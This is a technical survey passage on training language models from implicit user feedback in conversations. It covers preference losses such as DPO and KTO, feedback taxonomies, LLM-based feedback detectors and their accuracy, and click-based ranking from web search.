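# Learning from Implicit User Feedback in Dialogue: Preferences and Critiques

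## What implicit feedback is and how models are trained on preferences

In a conversation with a language model, implicit feedback is evidence about the quality of a response that comes from what the user does or writes next, without being asked for a rating. A user who gets a poor answer may correct it, rephrase the question, or close the window. Explicit feedback is what a developer requests through the interface, such as a thumbs up or down, a score, or a ranking of two answers.

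The distinction is older than chatbots. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) draws it for search engines, where a vote on a result costs the user extra effort, while clicks and time spent on a page come free with the search itself. Dialogue offers something richer than clicks, since the user's next move is often a sentence. (Usage varies. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, call a remark like "that's wrong" an explicit cue, because the user refers openly to the response. Nobody requested the remark, so on the definition above it is implicit.)

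The unit of data is the interaction triple, which *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) writes as (x, y, o). Here x is the conversation up to and including the user's latest request, y is the model's response, and o is the user's follow-up message. A conversation in which the user reacts to four responses yields four triples, which overlap because each later x contains the earlier exchanges. A response the user doesn't answer yields no triple. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 real conversations in WildFeedback, a curated dataset, ended after a single response and were therefore excluded.

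Developers want implicit feedback because users seldom rate responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 programmers in their sample wrote about 36,000 messages but clicked thumbs up or down on only about 200 turns, or 0.6%. About 83% of the messages came after a response and could in principle contain a reaction to it. A sentiment classifier labeled only around 8% as positive or negative in tone, which is still some thirteen times the rate of ratings. That 8% probably undercounts the useful messages, since a message like "use Python 3" corrects a response without expressing sentiment. Nam and colleagues attribute the scarcity of ratings to motivation, since a programmer in the middle of a task has little reason to stop and grade the assistant. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User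 Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that asking more insistently disrupts the conversation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for training directly on conversations from everyday use.

Implicit feedback can also be nonverbal. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read responses. With these signals, their model predicted people's preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% from the text alone. Few deployed systems have a camera on the reader, though, and most research uses verbal reactions.

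### The running example

A user pastes in a report and asks for a summary in three bullet points. The model writes a paragraph. The user replies, "I asked for bullets. And leave out the methodology."

Here x is the request together with the report, y is the paragraph, and o is the reply. In the reply, "I asked for bullets" refers to an instruction in x that the model missed, and anyone who had typed the same prompt could make the same complaint. "Leave out the methodology" adds a requirement that wasn't in the prompt, and another reader might have wanted the methodology most of all.

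Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found the same split in real logs, where a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions that it should be vegan. They had a language model judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to every future user with the same question. The bullets would pass this test, but the methodology probably would not. The model accepted 47.9% of the cases, and a human annotator who checked 165 of its verdicts marked 86.1% of them as correct.

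A second distinction, from Liu and colleagues, is between the polarity of feedback (whether the user was pleased) and its content (what the user wanted changed). A thumbs down on the paragraph would have given only the polarity. The training methods below differ considerably in how much of the content they can use.

### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

The model being trained is a policy, written π(y|x), which gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. The simplest way to change it is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of those responses more probable. In the running example, somebody would have to supply the three bullets, because the log contains only the paragraph. Training a model to imitate logged responses indiscriminately can make it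 worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the responses in WildFeedback, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older and weaker models had written some of those responses, and users had complained about many of them.

Judging two summaries is often easier than writing a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe, and so much of the field trains on preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, of which a judge chose one and rejected the other. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a reward r, and that the chance of A beating B is the logistic function of the difference:

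$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the bulleted summary has a reward of 1.5 and the paragraph 0.5, the difference is 1 and the bulleted summary wins about 73% of the time. With equal rewards, each wins half the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and comparisons alone can't determine how good a response is in absolute terms.

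Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older procedure, uses this model in two stages. The developer first fits a reward model, a network that scores each response, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over many pairs. The developer then trains the policy to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

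Rafailov and colleagues showed that the first stage is unnecessary. The policy that best solves the penalised problem has a known form, and one can rearrange that form to express the reward through the policy itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to x, which is hopeless to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where one reward is subtracted from another for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

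$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

with y_w the chosen and y_l the rejected response.

Suppose the bullets are the chosen response, the paragraph is the rejected one, and β is 0.1. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Some steps later, the log-ratio is +2 for the bullets (the policy now makes them about seven times as probable as the reference does) and −3 for the paragraph (about a twentieth as probable). The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. The next update pushes the probability of the bullets up and that of the paragraph down, with a weight of σ(−0.5), about 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. Pairs that the policy already orders well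 therefore change it less. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### The missing comparison

All of this assumes two responses to one prompt, but a chat log holds only one. The user in the running example never saw a bulleted version beside the paragraph, so there is no choice to record. By contrast, a search results page shows many links at once, so a click on the third is some evidence against the first two. On some chat sites, such as Chatbot Arena, users rank two answers from anonymous models, but those rankings are explicit feedback. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that preference datasets "do not occur naturally in the wild" and that most data from user logs consists of single responses.

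Having only one response per prompt is a mathematical problem for DPO as well as a practical one. The normalizing term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt but remains in the equation when there is only one.

A developer can try to predict the missing comparison. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes a function that scores a chatbot's turn, trained on labels drawn from the human turns that follow. The function can rank any number of candidate responses, including ones no user saw. Its quality is limited by that of its labels, which the paper treats as coarse proxies.

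The developer can also construct the comparison by having a model write a second response and pairing it with the logged one. In the running example, the three bullets would be the chosen response and the paragraph the rejected one. But if the new response also follows the second half of the user's reply by omitting the methodology, and the pair keeps the original prompt, the policy learns to omit content without any reason in the prompt to do so.

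The remaining course is to avoid comparisons altogether. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trains on single responses with a label of good or bad. It takes its name from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Write r for the log-ratio of a response, as in DPO but without β. The loss is the average of λ − v, where

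$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{for a good response} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{for a bad one} \end{cases}$$

and λ is λ_D or λ_U to match. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between policy and reference model, so it measures how far the policy has moved in general. In practice Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching prompts in a batch with responses to other prompts. It does the work of the absent second response: if the policy raises the probability of good responses by some blunt change that raises everything, z₀ rises too and the gain disappears.

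Suppose the paragraph alone is labeled "bad", with a log-ratio of −3, β = 0.1, λ_U = 1 and z₀ = 0. Then v is σ(0.3), about 0.57, and the loss is about 0.43, down from 0.5 before training. This calculation doesn't use the bullets, so the policy learns that the paragraph was bad but has to learn elsewhere what would have been good.

The two weights λ_D and λ_U matter for chat logs because users complain far more often than they praise. With one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the good ones ten to fifteen times as heavily. They report that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than its DPO counterpart after they discarded up to 90% of the good examples. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which cut the training data by 72%. The resulting model beat the dataset's own target answers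 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error (about 3.6 points either way) overlap, so the safer reading is that the model did no worse than DPO. The experiment shows that the loss doesn't need pairs, but the good and bad labels still came from people who had ranked responses against one another. It therefore leaves open whether a label guessed from a complaint like "I asked for bullets" is as good as one from a ranking.

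Richemond and colleagues object that KTO uses one reference point for a whole batch, although the right baseline differs between prompts because some requests are easy to satisfy and others almost always end in a complaint. Their alternative, direct reward optimisation, trains a second network V(x) to estimate the baseline for each prompt. At the same time, it trains the policy so that τ times each response's log-ratio is as close as possible to the response's reward minus V(x). The reward comes from outside (1 for a thumbs up, say), and τ is a constant that plays the part of β. V(x) takes the place of the uncomputable log Z(x) in DPO. On UltraFeedback, where another model had scored the responses, their method clearly outperformed KTO with T5 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. These models are small by present standards, and again the scores did not come from users in conversation.

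### Policy gradients and distillation

Another family of methods asks only for a number that tells how much better or worse than expected a response turned out. This number is the advantage, A. A policy gradient update moves the weights in the direction

$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

which raises the probability of the response when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. If the reply in the running example becomes an advantage of −1 for the whole paragraph, the update pushes down every token in it, including those that reported the findings correctly.

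Training on old logs is also difficult because the standard derivation assumes that the policy being trained wrote the responses. In WildChat, a large public collection of conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote them, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that an unbiased correction would need token probabilities that the dataset lacks. Richemond and colleagues describe another consequence of this mismatch. In ordinary policy gradients, subtracting a baseline such as V(x) only reduces the noise in the updates, but when another model wrote the responses, omitting the baseline biases the updates.

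Distillation uses no reward. A student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for the next token, usually by minimising a KL divergence. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Hinton and others (2015) for the technique. A distribution gives the student more information than a single text because it also covers other likely tokens. The teacher is usually a stronger model, but Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same model in both roles. The student is given only x, while the teacher, called the hindsight policy, is given x and the follow-up message o. If o is "I asked for bullets", the hindsight policy should give a low probability to the opening words of a paragraph. The student can learn from the difference at each token, without a rating or a second response.

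The idea that a model could learn from the replies to its answers goes back at least to Weston (2016), *Dialog-based Language Learning*. He built question-and-answer exercises with a simulated teacher. After a short story, the teacher asks "Where is Mary?", the learner answers "bedroom", and the teacher responds "No, the answer is kitchen." The learner's answers came from a fixed policy that was right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. Weston compared imitating all of these answers, imitating only the rewarded ones (a simplified policy gradient), and what he named forward prediction, in which the model learns to predict the teacher's reply.

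In one exercise, the teacher gave verbal feedback but no rewards. Imitating rewarded answers reached only 20% to 29% accuracy, because there were none to imitate, while forward prediction reached 98% to 100%. On a much larger set of questions about films, imitation reached 21% to 22% and forward prediction 53% to 60%. Weston's explanation is that a model cannot predict whether the teacher will approve of an answer unless it has some idea of the right answer. Rewards still helped where they existed, and the best results overall came from combining the two methods.

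The teacher in these exercises spoke in templates, and the learner's mistakes were spread evenly over the possible answers. Weston suspected that this even spread made the task easier, so he tested it in an exercise where the teacher only confirmed or rejected answers. When half of the mistakes were the word "bathroom", forward prediction's accuracy fell from 93% to 68%. A user who wants bullets and then also wants the methodology removed is much harder to predict than that teacher.

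## Finding feedback in conversation logs

Real users, unlike Weston's simulated teacher, mix reactions with new questions and small talk without saying which is which. "Can you make it shorter?" may be a complaint about a long answer or just the next task. To train on such messages, researchers must first decide what counts as feedback and then find it in hundreds of thousands of conversations. Their definitions differ, and their estimates of how common feedback is range from about 13% of conversations to 92% of follow-up messages.

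### What counts as feedback

In their 2024 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort feedback into five classes, which they adapted from earlier work on how people respond to a chatbot's errors. A user who gets a paragraph instead of the bullets in the running example could react in any of these ways:

- Repeat or rephrase: "Summarize the report in three bullet points." The user makes the request again, as if the conversation were starting over.
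- Make aware with correction: "No, I wanted bullets, not a paragraph."
- Make aware without correction: "That's wrong."
- Ask for clarification: "Does the second finding cover all the regions?" The user wants something that the response should have contained.
- Positive feedback: "Great, thanks!"

One author read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from the Chatbot Arena site, and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. These contained 101 cases of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 bare statements that something was wrong, and 9 cases of praise.

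Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted classes that a reader can tie to particular words without guessing at the user's mood, so they left out "ignore and continue", a class from the earlier work in which the user passes over an error. A reader can recognize that silence as feedback only if they already know the response was wrong. Users probably pass over errors often. In 100 conversations sampled from a 2019 chatbot dataset, earlier annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 cases of feedback, so most of the errors drew no comment.

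The boundaries between the classes are not always clear. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' prompt for their automatic detector, the example of a rephrasing starts "Actually, I wanted..." and the example of a correction starts "No. I wanted you to...". The reply in the running example, "I asked for bullets", fits both, since it repeats an instruction and points out that the model missed it.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, use a longer list, with nine labels for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction. They call each label a rubric, meaning a short written criterion that a message either meets or doesn't. The satisfaction rubrics are gratitude, praise, acknowledgment, learning something new, compliance (the user follows the model's suggestion), humor, sharing personal details, positive closure, and "getting there", where the user sees progress but isn't yet content. For dissatisfaction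 they are:

- negative feedback, which means open annoyance or frustration;
- revision, where the user asks for changes or keeps asking similar questions;
- factual error;
- insufficient detail;
- style;
- ignored, where the response missed the request altogether;
- lower quality than the user is used to from other tools;
- unrealistic expectation, where the user won't accept what the model cannot do;
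- no engagement, where the user doesn't answer the model's questions.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' classes describe what the user does, while many of Shi and colleagues' dissatisfaction rubrics also record what was wrong with the response. A complaint about a wrong date and a complaint about a stiff tone would both be "make aware with correction" in the five-class scheme, but Shi and colleagues would label the first "factual error" and the second "style". Their definition of style gives bullet points versus a paragraph as an example, so the running example would count as style. It would also count as revision, because their scheme allows several labels for one message. In a hand-labeled sample, revision made up about 50% of the dissatisfaction labels, factual error 19% and style 7%. Another 5% were unrealistic expectations, which a developer might not want to count as faults in the response.

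The rubrics for satisfaction include much more than praise. Shi and colleagues may count a user's joke or mention of a sick dog as a sign of satisfaction, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues would leave out such a message because nothing in it refers to the response.

The rubrics come from SPUR, a method that Lin and others published in 2024. They prompted GPT-4 recursively to generalize from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, producing one list of patterns that accompany satisfaction and another of patterns that accompany dissatisfaction. A language model can then use the lists to score unrated conversations. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a SPUR-style prompt for this scoring step. The model receives both lists and a conversation, checks the rubrics one by one, and returns the matching rubrics' numbers, a verdict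 of satisfied or dissatisfied, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason. SPUR has no neutral verdict, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), which uses it as a baseline, treats scores within a band around zero as neutral.

This makes good use of scarce ratings, because a small number of clicks can yield rubrics for a much larger number of conversations. People can also read the rubrics and object to them. The weakness is that the rubrics will be skewed if the few people who rate responses complain about different things than everyone else. Shi and colleagues adapted the existing rubrics with minor changes and applied them to WildChat, instead of deriving new ones from that data.

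### How a detector works

There are too many logs to read by hand, so all of these groups used language models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, one whole conversation at a time, with a definition and an example of each of the five classes. They told it to copy the words that contain feedback and name the class, in JSON, a format that programs can read. For the running example, a correct output might be the text "I asked for bullets" with the class "make aware with correction".

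A script then discards any item whose class isn't one of the five or whose copied text doesn't appear in any of the user's messages. The text check removes quotations that the model made up, but it can't detect a real quotation that isn't feedback. The procedure returned about 174,000 pieces of feedback from about 334,000 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The definitions were essential. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed the classes and asked for any text that reveals how satisfied the user is, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human annotation. Many were opening requests, which come before the model has given any answer to react to. Cutting the list to two classes didn't help much either, since Mixtral then produced classes that weren't on the list, such as "Asking for Assistance". They also had the model rate its confidence from 1 to 5 to filter out doubtful cases,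 but it gave more than 96% of cases a 5.

Liu and colleagues kept the five classes but changed the format. Their detector, GPT-4o-mini, reads the conversation and labels every user message after the first, with "no feedback" as a sixth option. They also added worked examples to the prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had found that examples seemed to confuse Mixtral, but with GPT-4o-mini the new prompt raised accuracy on the six labels from 22.3% to 49.0%.

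Shi and colleagues wrote a more elaborate prompt for GPT-4o. For each turn, the model first summarizes the user's message, then identifies whether it relates to the preceding conversation, what it is about and what the user is trying to do. Next, it lists every satisfaction and dissatisfaction rubric that applies. Finally, it classifies the message as feedback, a refinement of an earlier instruction, a new topic or a continuation. The output must have one entry per turn, in order, so a skipped message is easy to notice.

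### How accurate the detectors are

A detector's precision is the share of flagged messages that contain feedback, and its recall is the share of real feedback that it flags. In conversations where people had marked 101 cases of feedback, Mixtral flagged 134 passages, 58 of which matched, giving a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. To match, the extracted text had to lie within the passage a person had marked and be at least half as long. If the feedback class also has to be right, precision falls to 28% and recall to 38%. Mixtral never confused praise with complaint, the error that would do the most damage in training.

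Some of Mixtral's false positives are debatable. In one conversation, a user asked how the model worked, got a general answer, and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, but the human annotator considered it a new question.

People disagree about such cases too, and the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the fact that two annotators who label at random will sometimes coincide:

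$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is how often they agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For dissatisfaction, Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 81.8% of the time. Most messages contain no complaint, so their figures imply about 63% agreement by chance alone. Kappa is then (0.818 − 0.633) / (1 − 0.633), or 0.50. For satisfaction, kappa was 0.69.

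The table compares these results with the agreement among people. It also includes a more recent detector, described below, from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026).

| Detector | What it looked for | Precision | Recall | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Any feedback | 43% | 58% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Liu and colleagues) | Any feedback | 61.1% | 35.9% | 0.70 |
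| GPT-4o (Shi and colleagues) | Satisfaction | 73.2% | 73.6% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o (Shi and colleagues) | Dissatisfaction | 83.3% | 48.4% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Biswas and Lin) | Checking an answer | 89% | not measured | not measured |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Biswas and Lin) | Challenging an answer | 92% | not measured | not measured |

Human annotators in Liu and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.74 when separating positive, negative and no feedback, and 0.60 with all six labels. GPT-4o's kappas of 0.69 and 0.50 are nearly as high as those between Shi and colleagues' own annotators, so a better model could not score much higher on that measure unless the definitions also became clearer.

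GPT-4o-mini's figures come from Liu and colleagues' dense annotation, in which they labeled every user message after the first in about 109 conversations. In their sparse task, the detector sees one request, one response and one follow-up message that is always feedback. GPT-4o-mini reached a recall of 69.2% on that task. The dense task is much harder, and it is the one developers face when they mine raw logs.

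Suppose 500 of 1,000 follow-up messages contain feedback. At the 35.9% recall in the dense figures, the detector finds about 180 of the 500 and misses 320. Its precision is 61.1%, so it flags about 294 messages in total, of which 114 are false alarms. Of the 706 messages it doesn't flag, 320 (45%) contain feedback, so the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that the user was content.

Precision also depends on how common feedback is, so a figure measured on conversations full of complaints doesn't carry over directly to ordinary ones. In this example, the detector wrongly flags 114 of the 500 messages that have no feedback, or 23%. If it made errors at the same rate in a log where only 100 of 1,000 messages contain feedback, it would find 36 of them and wrongly flag about 205 of the other 900. Its precision would drop to 15%.

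This matters for both studies that used OpenAI's models. In Liu and colleagues' dense sample, 271 of 327 later messages (83%) contained feedback, according to their table of counts. A detector that labeled every message as feedback would therefore have had a precision of 83%, well above GPT-4o-mini's 61.1%. The published counts and rates aren't fully consistent, so I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison, but it gives little reason to trust an individual flag. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 50 conversations with just over 500 messages. Their scores imply that people found dissatisfaction in about 30% of those messages, but GPT-4o flagged only 4.4% across the whole corpus. Dissatisfaction was evidently much more common in the test conversations than in the rest, so GPT-4o's test precision of 83.3% may be too optimistic for the whole dataset.

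All of these detectors date from 2024 or are older models by now. Newer ones probably do better, but the evidence is still incomplete. Biswas and Lin used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from 2025, to label 489,283 follow-up messages as accepting an answer, checking it ("What is your source?"), challenging it ("The notice says Monday") or none of these. One person reviewed 200 messages labeled as checking and 200 labeled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. These are the highest precision figures in the table. However, the reviewer looked only at messages the model had flagged, so we don't know how many it missed. Checking and challenging may also be easier to recognize than feedback in general.

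Don-Yehiya and colleagues reran their 2024 extraction method in 2026 with a model from the same Qwen3 family. The human checks they describe cover later steps, such as deciding whether a piece of feedback applies to every user, so those checks don't measure how much the extraction itself has improved.

Results on a related task suggest that recall is still the weak point. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tests 16 language models on WildChat messages that conflict with the earlier conversation without openly revising it. When asked only to reply, the models handled an average of 19.79% of these cases correctly. They did better when asked to classify the messages, but still tended to mistake conflicts for normal dialogue. Feedback is usually more open than this, but a user who changes direction after a bad answer without saying so is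 signaling dissatisfaction in the same implicit way.

People agree more often on whether a message objects to an answer than on the broader question of whether a conversation completed the user's task. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged task completion in WildChat conversations, and their kappa was only 0.25. They disagreed mostly about conversations with no concrete task, such as one where the user says "Hi" and then leaves.

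### How common feedback is

The definitions and error rates make the conflicting frequency estimates easier to interpret. Several of these estimates are for conversations from the same source.

| Who labeled | Conversations | What was counted | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | 223 from LMSYS | Conversations | 35% |
| Mixtral (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | 1,000 from WildChat | Conversations | 48.5% |
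| GPT-4o (Shi and colleagues) | 148,715 from WildChat | Conversations | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 (Biswas and Lin) | 53,160 from WildChat | Follow-up messages | 17% (checking or challenging) |
| People (Liu and colleagues) | 74 from LMSYS | Follow-up messages | 72% |
| People (Liu and colleagues) | 34 from WildChat | Follow-up messages | 92% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that about 30% of the conversations in their manual annotation contain feedback. The 77 conversations with feedback are 35% of the 223 they kept, or 26% of the 300 they started with.

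Whether a study counts messages or conversations makes a large difference to its figures. A conversation counts if even one message in it contains feedback, so longer conversations are more likely to count. If every follow-up message had a 10% chance of containing feedback, independently of the others, 41% of conversations with five follow-up messages would contain some. Conversations in which Mixtral found feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for LMSYS as a whole. The share of messages should therefore be lower than the share of conversations. Liu and colleagues count messages, yet their figures are the highest in the table, so the choice of unit can't explain why they are high.

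This is partly due to selection, because their LMSYS conversations were the ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Even so, only 43 of 74 second messages in those conversations contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onward. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but a small one, and a few long conversations supplied much of it. Of its 179 messages, 86 came fifth or later in a conversation, and 85 of those contained feedback.

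The larger part probably comes from how the papers define feedback. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of implicit feedback, reasoning that the first plot didn't fully satisfy the user. That is reasonable, but almost any request that builds on an answer could then count as a request for something missing. Biswas and Lin treat a user who carries on without questioning the answer as accepting it, so they might well count a request for axis labels as acceptance.

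The gap between Mixtral's 48.5% and GPT-4o's 12.8% can't come from the dataset, because both models labeled multi-turn conversations from WildChat. Mixtral overcounts, flagging 134 passages where people found 101, while GPT-4o misses feedback, at least for dissatisfaction. A detector's flagged count divided by the true count equals its recall divided by its precision, which for GPT-4o is 48.4 / 83.3, or 0.58. If that ratio held across the corpus, the true share of dissatisfied messages would be about 7.6% instead of 4.4%. Correcting for both errors narrows the gap but leaves it wide. A likely reason for the rest is that Don-Yehiya and colleagues count requests for clarification as feedback, and these were the second most common class in their manual count. Shi and colleagues have no rubric for such requests, so one counts only if it also fits a rubric like "insufficient detail".

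The 12.8% figure slightly overstates the share of flagged conversations. It adds the 5,447 conversations with satisfaction to the 13,582 with dissatisfaction, so any conversation with both is counted twice. The share with at least one flag is between 9.1% and 12.8%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that feedback is becoming more common as models improve, because people expect more of them and talk to them more naturally. Their LMSYS sample had more than twice as much negative feedback per conversation as the 2019 dataset mentioned above. The two datasets have different users and purposes, so this comparison can't establish a trend.

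Developers who want clear complaints to train on should plan with the lower estimates, since a request for axis labels is a doubtful reason to mark a plot as bad. The higher estimates are more useful for measuring how often a first answer leaves the user needing more.

### Messages that don't fit the format

A single message can contain more than one kind of feedback. Liu and colleagues found this in only 5 of 443 annotated messages, and labeled each with the most informative kind present: correction first, then a statement that something is wrong without a correction, then clarification, then rephrasing. This order doesn't cover mixtures of praise and complaint, which they treat as impossible, although one of their examples is "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". Biswas and Lin similarly rank challenging above checking and checking above accepting, so a user who thanks the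 model and then disputes a date counts as challenging it.

Shi and colleagues record every label that applies, so they don't have to choose between labels. For "getting there", they instruct the model to look for dissatisfaction as well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extract passages instead of labeling whole messages, so one message can yield two items.

In the running example, "I asked for bullets. And leave out the methodology" would probably become one correction under Liu and colleagues' rule and two items under Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method. Extracting two items is better because only the first concerns something the prompt asked for. None of the label sets marks that difference, so if both passages are labeled "make aware with correction", a later training step will treat them alike unless someone adds another filter.

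Users can also give feedback on a response earlier than the last one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues exclude this case by defining feedback as referring to the model's latest response. Shi and colleagues likewise tell GPT-4o to judge each message against the response just before it. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption but list it as a limitation, because a user may want to revise something older.

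Suppose the model in the running example does produce three bullets. The user asks for a French translation, gets an accurate one, and then writes, "The second bullet should mention the costs." The English summary left them out. But the interaction triple pairs the complaint with the translation, so a detector that correctly recognizes the complaint will mark a good translation as bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback appears on average around the third turn, so there is often an earlier response the user could mean. A detector could predict which response the user means, but none of the output formats described above has a field for it.

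## Scoring and ranking responses by how users react

A detector can mark the paragraph in the running example as a failure, but the log contains no other answer to compare it with. One way to get a comparison is to predict how users would react to other answers and rank those answers by the predicted reactions.

### Clicks as comparisons

The idea comes from web search, where users always see several results they can compare. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims recorded each search as a version of the interaction triple, made up of the query, the ranking shown and the links the user clicked. In his example, someone searches for "support vector machine" and clicks the first, third and seventh of ten results.

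Joachims argued that clicks on those three pages don't show that they are relevant and the other seven irrelevant, because users click the most promising links among the few they look at, however good or bad those links are. On one university's search engine, the average position of a click was almost the same (between 6.0 and 6.3) under three ranking methods, although people judged the methods to differ substantially in quality.

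Joachims treats a clicked result as preferred to every higher-ranked result that the user skipped, because the user presumably saw those results and passed over them. If a user clicks the first, third and seventh results, the third is preferred to the second, and the seventh is preferred to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The click on the first result gives no preference because no result ranks above it. Joachims trained a scoring function to rank the preferred page in each pair higher, and after a couple of hundred training examples it outperformed Google for a particular group of users.

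The rule assumes that people read down the list. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tested this by tracking the eye movements of Cornell students who answered ten questions with Google. The 29 usable recordings showed that students mostly read from top to bottom and looked at far more results above a click than below it. Separate judges ordered the same results by how promising they looked. The preferences derived from clicks agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5%.

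The same study shows why a click means little by itself. When students clicked only one of the top two results, they chose the first in 19 of 20 cases where it was better, and still chose it in 5 of 7 cases where the second was better. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias. They also found a quality bias, in which students clicked on worse pages when the researchers secretly reversed Google's ranking. The skipping rule was about as accurate on the reversed lists as on normal ones. It counts a click only when the user has skipped a higher-ranked result, so trust in the top result can't produce a preference.

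They tested another rule, in which a clicked result is judged better than the unclicked one just below it. This rule was 84.1% accurate on the first dataset, which looks even better. But it always confirms Google's existing order, and it would be right 62.4% of the time even if users blindly clicked the first link every time. So a signal can agree well with human judgment and still contain little information about what the user thought.

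Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) later found that preferences inferred from clicks are also accurate across chains of reformulated queries. Reformulating a query is the closest equivalent in search to rephrasing a request in chat.

### Predicting the next reply

The researchers behind *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* replaced the skipped link with a prediction. They worked with BlenderBot, a chatbot for social conversation with about 3 billion parameters, and used 3.1 million of its messages from August 2022 to January 2023, along with as many from users. They labeled each of the bot's messages good or bad by a simple test of what the user did next:

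- Replied: the user wrote something rather than leaving.
- Length: the reply had at least 20 words, or at least 5 in a second version.
- Sentiment: the reply had at least 5 words and a positive tone. A looser version also accepted a neutral tone.
- Joy: the reply had at least 5 words and an emotion classifier labeled it joyful.

In the running example, "I asked for bullets. And leave out the methodology" has nine words, so the paragraph counts as good under "replied" and the 5-word test but bad under the 20-word test. It should also fail the tests for positive sentiment and joy. "Great, thanks!" is too short for every test except "replied", so most of these proxies would count a response that pleased the user as bad. The researchers added the minimum length because their sentiment and emotion classifiers struggled with very short messages. They hoped that millions of such crude labels would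 still be useful.

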